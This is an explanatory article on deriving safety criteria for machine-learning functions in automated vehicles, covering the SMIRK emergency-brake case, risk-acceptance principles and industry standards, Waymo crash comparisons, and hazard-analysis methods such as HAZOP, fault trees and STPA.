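# Deriving safety criteria for machine-learning functions in cars and other autonomous systems

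## What a safety criterion is and why a learned function needs a different one

Before a car, train or aircraft goes into service, its makers have to show that it is acceptably safe. They work out how the machine could hurt people, then set requirements on its parts, such as how quickly the brakes must respond or how far away a sensor must detect an obstacle. A safety criterion states such a requirement in full by specifying a property that a function must have, a measure of that property, a limit on the measure, and the conditions under which the limit must hold.

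Engineers have long written safety criteria for mechanical parts and for software that programmers write line by line. In machine learning, however, developers do not write out the function's rules. They collect examples, such as street images in which people have marked every pedestrian, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its output agrees with the marks. It is much less clear what to require of such a function, or how to turn "this car must not run people over" into a number that a developer can test a model against.

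### From hazard to data in one emergency brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator, and published its requirements and code (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When a collision is less than four seconds away, the software passes the latest camera image to a learned model that looks for a pedestrian. If the model finds one, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full power. The two models and the software around them form the machine-learning component.

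A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and SMIRK has two. It can miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver may still brake. It can also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Severity and controllability help determine the integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorously developers must work.

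The hazards lead to a safety requirement on the whole vehicle, which must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" addresses missed pedestrians, and the "only if" addresses ghost braking. The requirement applies inside the operating domain (called the operational design domain in road-vehicle standards), which is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. SMIRK's domain is very narrow, covering only a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

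The evidence that SMIRK meets its requirements goes into a safety case. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's safety case with AMLAS, a University of York procedure for arguing that learned components are safe.

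Developers cannot train a model directly from the vehicle requirement, so Borg and colleagues break it down. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away, and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. At the next level, accuracy must reach 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres, the component may miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, and false detections may not exceed 0.1% per image. These limits formally apply to the component, but the developers also used them to tune and test the detection model. The last group of criteria requires the data to include images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and every pace from standing still to 15 km/h, with every label correct.

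A limit on a model has a meaning for safety only together with a description of the component and the vehicle around it. At ten images per second, a false detection in one image out of a thousand would mean one every 100 seconds if the model ran continuously. No driver would accept a car that braked hard that often. In SMIRK, the model runs only when the radar detects something on a collision course, and further checks follow, so the same model causes far fewer ghost brakings.

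### The parts of a criterion

One of SMIRK's criteria has nearly everything that a criterion for a learned function needs.

| Part | In the SMIRK criterion |
|---|---|
| Property | The component detects a pedestrian |
| Measure | Share of images in which it misses that pedestrian |
| Limit | At most 20% of the images, in 99% of sequences |
| Conditions | Upright pedestrian on or near the road, within 80 m, less than 4 s from collision, inside the operating domain |
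| Time window | Five consecutive images, at ten images per second |
| Confidence | None given |

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sentence pattern with much the same slots. It has separate slots for the two numbers in the "limit" row, the threshold on the measure and the permitted probability of violating it.

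The conditions limit where the criterion applies. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range. At 110 km/h it would cover 122 metres in the same time, so extending the operating domain to that speed would require a new criterion and new data. The word "upright" excludes people who are sitting or lying on the road. Borg and colleagues did not design SMIRK to detect them, so a detector could meet every criterion and still miss someone who had fallen.

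The time window matters because detectors with the same miss rate can behave differently. Suppose a detector misses about 7% of images. If the misses are evenly spaced, every window of five images contains at most one, and the detector passes. If they fall at random, about 96% of windows pass, short of the required 99%. If they all come in one run, about 93% pass, and the car may fail to detect a person for several seconds. This last case is the dangerous one, and it is realistic because whatever hides a person in one image is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

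Confidence is how far the test result can be trusted. Seven misses in 100 independent test images and 700 misses in 10,000 both give a miss rate of 7%, but with the smaller test the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. Shahbeigi and colleagues include a placeholder for confidence but leave its treatment to later work.

### Why "when X, the software shall do Y" fails

Requirements for ordinary software usually take the form "when some condition holds, the software shall give some response". For the emergency brake, this would be "when a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path, the detector shall report it". Both the condition and the response are problematic here, even though the requirement looks clear.

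Nobody can define "pedestrian" exactly. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" using "human", and each new term needs another definition. Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It matters here because the software receives only pixels, which are far removed from the concept of a human being.

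ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, calls for a specification detailed enough to implement from. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the verification and testing methods the standard recommends and found that about half cannot be used without a specification.

In practice, the people who label the training images decide what counts as a pedestrian. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research organisations about the instructions given to labellers. Teams were unsure whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. One quality expert with 18 years of experience called unambiguous instructions impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous". Their companion study on labelling errors, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled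 Perception System Development* (2025), reports the same kind of doubt about a pedestrian on a scooter.

Labellers also disagree with themselves. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) describes how a person's idea of a category shifts during labelling. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a literature survey, cites this result as a warning for safety work. The figure probably does not carry over to street scenes, where most pedestrians are easy to recognise. But wrong labels in a test set make every error rate measured with it less accurate, so engineers cannot check a limit much tighter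 than the labelling error. SMIRK avoids this problem only because its simulator records where it draws each pedestrian.

The second half of the sentence, "shall report it", fails because a learned detector will sometimes not report it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the US science advisory body, finds that learned components have significant error rates, partly because cameras capture incomplete information and partly because the components are statistical. Debugging cannot bring the rate to zero. SMIRK's documents require the component to identify pedestrians in "all valid scenarios", but a few lines later they allow it to miss 7% of them. Somebody has to decide how much less than "all" is enough, and the traditional form does not allow for that decision.

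Adding an average accuracy to the criterion does not make it adequate. Suppose a test set has 950 people on the pavement and 50 in the road. A detector that finds everyone on the pavement but misses half the people in the road scores 97.5%, above SMIRK's 93%. Training can push a model towards this result because, as the National Academies explain, learning algorithms usually minimise average error and will accept worse performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. They propose dividing the operating domain into scenarios and requiring much lower error rates where the harm would be worse. Borg and colleagues partly do this by counting only pedestrians on or close to the road and reporting results separately for groups such as children, running pedestrians and people partly out of view.

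Ideally, according to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), a component would instead detect everything that affects how the vehicle should be driven, and nothing else. The paper's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car did not correctly identify her bicycle as an imminent collision until just before impact. The aim is sound but hard to write down as a criterion, because what affects the driving depends on speed, road layout and what other road users are about to do.

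### Partial specification

If engineers cannot write a full definition, they can still write down the parts they are sure of. Salay and Czarnecki call this a partial specification, a formal constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy, even though the constraints together do not determine the correct output for every input.

For a detector *F* that answers yes or no to an image *I*, they describe several types of constraint. A sufficient condition identifies definite members of the class. For example, a pedestrian detector must answer yes if the image shows a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected. A necessary condition rules objects out. For example, an object eight feet tall or more is not a pedestrian. An invariant requires the answer to stay the same when a change *g* is made to the image, written *F(g(I)) = F(I)*. Examples of *g* include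 moving the whole image one pixel to the right and adding snow.

Constraints like these cover a potentially unlimited number of images, which no test set can do. Developers can use them to check the training data or test the finished model, and the vehicle's software can apply them while driving. For instance, when the detector's confidence is low, the software could treat anything under eight feet tall as a pedestrian.

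Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that the approach has limits. "Leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". The conditions are very likely to hold but not certain, since a shop-window mannequin satisfies the sufficient one without being a pedestrian. Most of the hard cases, such as a wheelchair user or a person half hidden by another object, fall between the two conditions, where the constraints don't determine the correct classification. Salay and Czarnecki therefore pair the partial specification with requirements on the data set, which must cover the range of possible inputs and cover the riskier ones more densely.

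They also suggest avoiding the problem where possible. The requirement "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified completely and programmed by hand, and a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. This works when stopping for any obstacle is acceptable, but it would not work for SMIRK, where braking for a traffic cone counts as ghost braking.

### What is missing, and what a method would have to deliver

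Safety criteria for learned functions date back to at least 2003, when Kurd and Kelly proposed a set for neural networks, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins found many partial answers and few complete ones in the field. Traceability was the weakest area. They found few concrete ways to link a requirement on the system to one on a model, and one proposal that mapped the links in a matrix did not justify them. Robustness, meaning that a function keeps its performance when inputs are disturbed or conditions change, has no agreed formal definition. Authors ask for "sufficient" or "complete" data, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that offered a reference to compare a data set against. Common measures such as recall, the share of real pedestrians that a model finds, do not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation. It is also hard to say when a partial specification is sufficient.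 AMLAS and its companion procedure for whole systems set out what developers must demonstrate, but they do not give detailed methods for writing or judging the requirements.

Researchers have begun to close some of these gaps, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins themselves worked on the 2025 case study that proposed the sentence pattern above. The list still shows roughly what a general method would have to provide.

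1. Every criterion traces back to a hazard, with a reason for the number. SMIRK manages the first part. The 93%, however, comes from a worked example in AMLAS, and Borg and colleagues then checked that their system could reach it. Nothing in that history explains why 90% would be too low.
2. The criteria together are sufficient. If the component meets all of them, the risk from the whole vehicle stays within the acceptance criterion, the level of risk that society or a regulator judges tolerable. An accuracy of 93% does not by itself tell anyone how many pedestrians the car will hit.
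3. Engineers can test each criterion with an amount of data that they can realistically collect, and with labels accurate enough for the limit in question.
4. The criteria exist before the design does. This is harder than it sounds. The National Academies describe designers who first run trial training, see how accuracy grows with the amount of data, and then choose a target that balances the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. That is sensible engineering, but a target chosen this way reflects what is achievable. Without a separate limit that starts from the harm, the designers have no way of finding out that the achievable is not good enough.
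5. People in another industry can follow the same steps. They should not expect to reuse the numbers. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that is physically the same in a factory and in a retirement home, where the hazards and the ways of controlling them are nevertheless different.

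## How industries decide how much risk is acceptable

To derive safety criteria, engineers start from the acceptance criterion for the whole system. Risk here means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Engineering standards define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, but this definition does not specify how much risk is unacceptable.

The acceptable level of risk in automated driving cannot be zero. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, point out that developers cannot foresee everything that may happen on an open road, and that overly cautious driving makes a car less useful as transport. A law that treated zero risk as possible would leave developers unsure what it requires, or keep the cars off the market. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, avoids this by defining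 a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

### Four principles for setting the limit

ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for harm that occurs without anything having broken, such as when a camera system does not recognise an unusual object. It lets developers choose their acceptance criterion and lists four principles that can justify the choice. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues say they know of only one alternative to these principles, a target of effectively no incidents across a whole fleet.

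The rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) comes from British safety law. It requires operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The duty becomes stricter as technology improves, so when a better camera becomes cheap, the old one is no longer good enough. However, the rule does not limit the harm that remains. A sign reader that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can build at a reasonable price, but a car that relied on it would still regularly drive through junctions without stopping. Regulators therefore apply the rule only below an upper limit on risk, which has to come from a different criterion.

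French railways require a new system to be, taken as a whole, at least as good as the one it replaces (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB). Passengers already accept the old system, and its accident record sets the maximum risk for the new one. Because the comparison covers the whole system, designers may accept more risk in one place if they remove more elsewhere. But the principle needs a comparable predecessor, which a driverless taxi does not have. It also allows a new system to be dangerous if the old one was.

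Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is a German principle that caps the risk from a technical system relative to natural death rates. The European rail standard EN 50126 shows how to calculate the cap. The death rate is lowest among older children and young teenagers, at about 2 in 10,000 per year. If a person uses up to 20 technical systems, and all of them together may add no more than that, each may add at most 1 death per 100,000 people per year. This limit protects every individual and can be set without an existing system for comparison. However, the figure of 20 is a guess, and the cap ignores the risk of whatever the new system replaces. The cap is also very strict for driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, that is a risk of death of roughly 1 in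 8,000 per year, or about twelve times the cap. Driverless cars that halved the death rate would still exceed the cap by a factor of about six.

The fourth principle, a positive risk balance, requires only that the machine cause less harm than human operators do. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) connects it with the recommendations of the German Ethics Commission of 2017. The argument for it is that if a machine is safer than the drivers it replaces, more people will die while we wait for a better one. One objection is that total harm can fall while some people become worse off. For example, a car that saved many occupants but killed a few more pedestrians could pass. ISO 21448 partly guards against this with a further condition, cited by Putze, Westhofen and colleagues in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), that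 no known scenario may lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

People also disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, an industry white paper that uses the risk balance, defines acceptable risk partly as risk acceptable to the developing company. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that this seems to give developers too much say, although the white paper also mentions legal and social criteria.

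A comparison with human drivers must also specify which drivers. The white paper uses the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Regulators have chosen a stricter standard. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The January draft required a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports.

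### What a comparison with human drivers can establish

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with a serious or fatal injury was 95% lower.

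The figure of 3.77 depends partly on how Waymo's researchers calculate it. They start from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and correct for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that last correction, the 82% would fall to about 74%. Location matters even more, since the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The unit also matters. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous.

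IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, supports the main finding. The institute, which US insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

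Some of the benefit comes from having nobody in the car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that driverless cars were carrying no passengers in 52% of their crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Jang measured how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash, so this does not mean that 42% of Waymo's reduction disappears. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off, and its own airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, who are outside the car in any case, were down 93%.

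There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver does on the same city streets. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths in 271 million miles, and chance alone could easily make that one or six. Waymo itself considers its mileage too low for a separate result on fatal crashes. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow.

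The comparison also does not show that the cars meet the UN standard. Waymo judges how well its software avoids collisions against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. But nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. This makes the regulators' stricter baseline much harder to measure than the average driver, though it is easier to defend. Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before release, using a safety case, and does not offer the later crash data as proof. A developer who needs a limit for a pedestrian detector that does not exist yet can take only the human crash rate from the comparison, as a ceiling for the whole vehicle.

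### From severity to a target in four industries

Older industries have turned their principles into tables where engineers look up a grade or a failure rate based on how bad the outcome would be.

For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), where a high C means that people can hardly prevent the harm. Suppose a fault makes an emergency brake like SMIRK, but used on a busy road, brake hard for no reason. The car behind may hit it at a speed that kills someone, so severity is S3. If another car follows closely for more than a tenth of the driving time, exposure is E4. If fewer than 90% of following drivers could avoid the collision, controllability is C3. The standard combines the ratings in a table. When all three ratings are at least 1, using the table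 is equivalent to adding their digits. A sum of 10 gives integrity level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. This hazard scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets level D.

Suppose a colleague argues that 95% of following drivers would stop in time (C2), and that cars follow closely only 5% of the time (E3). The sum drops to 8 and the level to B, even though the design hasn't changed. Experts can reasonably disagree about both estimates.

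For software, the integrity level governs only the rigour of development, such as which tests to run, and sets no failure rate. Random hardware failures do have a numerical target, which at level D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. A detector that misses a pedestrian while every part works as designed falls under ISO 21448 instead, which has no integrity levels. Severity and controllability become yes-or-no questions, and the first risk evaluation leaves out exposure. If the harm is possible and not generally controllable, the developer has to set an acceptance criterion. Putze and colleagues consider this a step back from ISO 26262 and note that ISO 21448 gives no general reason for it. However, ISO 21448 does require developers to state a level of risk, which software integrity levels do not.

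Aircraft engineers sort failures into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Only the last three have numerical targets, which are 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour respectively. In their guidance for large aeroplanes, regulators derive the catastrophic target from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assume that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, a figure they call arbitrary, so each may occur at most once per billion hours. Engineers then divide each target among the components that could cause the failure, which gives a learned component its maximum failure rate.

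Railway engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, which is how often per hour a dangerous state such as a false green signal may occur. The rate determines the integrity level of the function that prevents it, from level 1 (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour) to level 4 (10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸). Under European Union law, railways can justify a risk by following recognised codes of practice, showing that the new system is as safe as a similar reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. For technical systems whose risk they estimate, the law accepts a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour if a failure could directly kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ if it could kill only a few. Comparison with a reference system is the French principle in legal form, and it has the same weakness here, because a camera that watches the track for obstacles replaces a train driver's eyes, which have no recorded failure rate.

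Machine builders use performance levels from a to e, defined in ISO 13849. To choose a level for a hazard, such as a press closing on a hand, they ask whether the injury would be permanent, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury would be permanent, exposure is frequent and people could not get out of the way, the hazard requires level e, which allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If the worker could pull the hand away, level d is enough, and the permitted rate is ten times higher.

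| Industry | What engineers rate | Strictest target |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure, controllability | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures, no rate for software |
| Cars, ISO 21448 | Severity and controllability, yes or no | The developer sets and justifies it |
| Aircraft | Severity | Below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| Rail | Severity, or comparison with a reference system | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour |
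| Machinery | Severity, exposure, chance of avoiding harm | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |

Two levels with the same exponent are not necessarily equivalent, because their failure rates refer to different kinds of failure and different kinds of hour.

### Turning failures per encounter into failures per hour

Most of these targets are rates per hour. Developers of a learned detector usually measure something else, namely how often it fails when there is something to detect. The natural unit for this is the encounter, one meeting between the vehicle and an object that it must detect, which usually lasts for many camera images. Betschinske and colleagues describe the conversion that ISO 21448 uses:

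failures per hour = probability of failure per encounter × encounters per hour

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian completely in one encounter out of 100,000. On a quiet country road the car meets someone in its path once in 50 hours, and in a city centre 30 times an hour. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| | Country road | City centre |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per hour | 0.02 | 30 |
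| Missed pedestrians per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Average time between misses | 5 million hours | 3,300 hours |
| Miss probability allowed by a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The same detector fails 1,500 times as often per hour in the city as on the country road. To meet the same hourly target in the city, it could miss only one pedestrian in 300 million. Per kilometre, the ratio rises to 4,800 if the car travels at 80 km/h on the country road and 25 km/h in the city, because it takes longer to cover each kilometre in the city. An hourly target therefore has no meaning for a detector until someone has estimated how often encounters with pedestrians happen in the operating domain.

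IEC 61508, the general standard from which several industries took their integrity levels, limits failures on two scales. If a safety function has to act no more than once a year, the limit is a probability of failure per use. If it has to act more often, the limit is a failure rate per hour. At level 3 the upper limits are 10⁻³ per use and 10⁻⁷ per hour. The two agree at about one use per year, since a year has 8,760 hours and 10⁻³ divided by 8,760 is roughly 10⁻⁷. A pedestrian detector in a city has to act far more often than that, so quoting the per-use figure would make it look much safer than it is.

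Both numbers in the conversion are estimates, and their uncertainties add up. If a developer has 95% confidence in the miss probability and 95% in the encounter rate, the standard guarantees only 90% confidence in the result.

### How ISO 21448 splits an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion limits harm, but a developer can only influence the behaviour that leads to it. The standard's example is ghost braking by an emergency brake, with rear-end collisions caused by human drivers as the benchmark. The average distance between these collisions is the distance all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of collisions that year. Ghost braking may not happen more often than once in that distance. The developer can add a safety factor.

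This treats every ghost braking as a collision, which is too strict, because often nobody is behind the car. An annex to the standard therefore splits the criterion:

*A* = *R* × *P*(exposure | behaviour) × *P*(not controllable | exposure) × *P*(severe | not controllable)

*A* is the tolerated rate of harm and *R* is the permitted rate of the hazardous behaviour. The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, again with invented figures, that society tolerates one injury from ghost braking per 100 million kilometres. A car is following closely in 20% of ghost brakings, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 25% of those cases, and 10% of the collisions injure someone. One ghost braking in 200 therefore causes an injury (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.005), so the permitted rate is one ghost braking per 500,000 kilometres instead of one per 100 million. Developers welcome the looser limit because driving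 far enough to prove the stricter one is usually impractical.

Betschinske and colleagues consider the method mathematically clear and ready to use, but only if each factor depends solely on the one before it. They draw on Putze and colleagues, who found that the formula leaves out conditions. For example, the last factor should be the probability of a severe outcome given the loss of control, the exposure *and* the hazardous behaviour.

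The omission can matter a great deal. For example, the developer might have taken the 25% and the 10% from general traffic data, while this detector triggers ghost braking mainly on fast roads, where bridges cast hard shadows. Drivers behind are going faster there, so perhaps 50% of them cannot avoid the collision and 40% of the collisions injure someone. One ghost braking in 25 then causes an injury. A car that ghost-brakes once per 500,000 kilometres, the full allowance, would cause eight times the tolerated harm, even though every factor was correct for average traffic.

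The standard's example assumes that the three probabilities are "known from field data". Putze and colleagues dispute this too, because the probabilities depend on the system itself. A car that takes motorways where possible will have a truck in front of it more often than one that avoids them. Betschinske and colleagues add that the problem is worst for systems that drive continuously, because these help to create the situations they end up in. An emergency brake that acts only occasionally has less influence on the situations it meets, so data from human traffic are a safer source for it.

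The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, when several can lead to the same injury. In an example from Putze and colleagues, sheets of ice lie on the roof of a truck ahead. The automated car may follow too closely because its sensors cannot see the ice, and then the ice hits it. Or the ice is already falling, and the car swerves in a badly planned way and is hit all the same. Both routes have to fit within one acceptance criterion. Putze and colleagues therefore replace the single product with a sum over every combination of trigger, behaviour and hazardous event:

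*P*(harm) ≤ Σ *P*(trigger) × *P*(behaviour | trigger) × *P*(event | behaviour, trigger) × *P*(harm | event, behaviour, trigger)

The sum is an upper limit, so overlaps between the routes make the result too cautious rather than too lenient. Developers have to justify every probability in it for their own system, whereas the simple formula needed three numbers from traffic statistics. The limit holds only if the list includes every way the harm can come about. If it omits a behaviour that nobody has thought of, the calculated risk is too low.

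## Finding the errors of a learned function that can cause harm

To apply an acceptance criterion to a pedestrian detector, engineers have to know which of the detector's mistakes can hurt someone. *The Missing Link* (2022) points out that safety cases for automated driving lack an argument connecting requirements on the vehicle to requirements on a learned component.

To find the errors that can cause harm, engineers start from the function's task, the architecture around it and the operating domain. They produce a ranked list of errors and the situations in which each one matters. For an emergency brake, an entry might read "misses a person standing in the lane for more than a second, at 50 km/h, from less than 40 metres away". Engineers then add a limit to the entry to make it a safety criterion.

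### Tracing an error to the vehicle's movements

In most automated cars, the planning software relies on a list of objects from the perception function and has no way to check it. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) looks for cases where the list differs from the real road enough to be dangerous. Small differences are unavoidable because sensors have limited resolution and processing takes time.

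Molloy and McDermid's method adapts HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which chemical engineers examine the pipes of a plant by asking what would happen with "no" flow, "more" flow or "reverse" flow. For perception, "no" means a missed object, "as well as" means an object reported where there is none, and "other than" means a wrong class. Molloy and McDermid add "intermittent" for an object that the detector finds, loses and finds again. Analysts take one driving scenario at a time, apply each word to each piece of information the car uses, and record the effect, the possible causes and any new requirement.

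Most of the examples below come from their study. The misplaced truck comes from *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and the long-lasting phantom comes from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026).

| Error | Example | Possible effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A pedestrian partly hidden by a tree | It does not brake |
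| False | An obstacle that does not exist | It brakes hard and the car behind hits it |
| Misplaced | A truck that seems farther away than it is | It brakes too late or too gently |
| Misclassified | The moon taken for an amber traffic light | It slows when nobody behind expects it |
| Late | A pedestrian recognised 1.2 seconds before impact | It has no room left to stop |
| Intermittent | An object whose class keeps changing | It predicts the object's path wrongly |
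| Persistent | A phantom vehicle that lasts 19 seconds | It keeps slowing down for nothing |

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 made several of these errors together. Its software repeatedly changed how it classified her and discarded the record of her movement each time. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road. Engineers who examined only the detector might have considered the changing label minor, because the danger came from how the next piece of software responded to it. The analysis therefore needs the system's architecture as an input.

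Many errors cause no harm. A Tesla displayed a crossing truck where there was only a cloud, and Molloy and McDermid think this was probably harmless because the shape would disappear as the car drove on. Other errors are easy to catch. If a sensor reports a negative distance to the vehicle ahead, a simple check can reject the value as physically impossible.

### Fault trees and STPA

With guide words, analysts start from an error and work out its effect. They can also start from the harm and look for its causes, classically with a fault tree. They write one unwanted event at the top, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and its causes below, noting whether each is enough alone or only in combination with others. They continue down to basic failures whose probability they can estimate. Suppose a camera misses a person in one encounter out of 1,000 and a radar in one out of 100,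 and the car fails to brake only if both miss. If the misses are independent, the top event happens in one encounter out of 100,000. The aircraft calculation in the next section uses this kind of tree.

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) in 2004. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. The steps for an emergency brake are as follows.

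1. Name the losses to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian, and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure. The brake controller sends commands to the brakes and gets feedback from the camera and the radar, and the driver can override it.
3. List the unsafe control actions. The controller may fail to brake when someone is ahead, brake when the road is clear, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon.
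4. For each unsafe action, work out how it could come about, including what the controller would have to "believe" about the road.

The difference matters most when no component has failed. SMIRK brakes only if a second model rates the camera image as similar enough to its training data. Suppose a person in a carnival costume steps into the road. The detector recognizes the person, but the second model rejects the image as unfamiliar, and the car drives on. Every part has worked as designed, so an analyst who builds a tree from component failures could easily overlook this case. An analyst using STPA has already listed "fails to brake when someone is ahead" and must ask how it could happen.

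According to *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), the main advantage of STPA is that many of the causes it uncovers involve no failure. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2024) report in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* that ISO 21448 suggests STPA for finding the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour. Fault trees can also cover some of these causes if they are extended, as Zeller does, to include weaknesses of an algorithm alongside failures.

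*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA and fault trees with FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis), in which analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Participants were 12% more effective at deriving software safety requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and 21% more effective than with fault trees. STPA took 22 minutes longer on average than FMEA, and fault trees were the most efficient of the three. The experiment did not focus on learned functions, so its evidence about them is only indirect.

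STPA does not produce probabilities. A developer who needs an error rate can use STPA to find the causes and then use a fault tree to divide the permitted rate among them.

### What analysts have found in learned perception

*Application of STPA for the Elicitation of Safety Requirements* (Acar-Celik, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use of STPA on a learned car component, by a team that included engineers from Bosch, BMW and Continental. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), the team derived requirements for the conditions that trigger poor performance and linked them to measurable properties of the component. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed similar work in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* and found that it left out the development process and the inside of the network. They added both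 in their own version, DeepSTPA, and tried it on an emergency brake.

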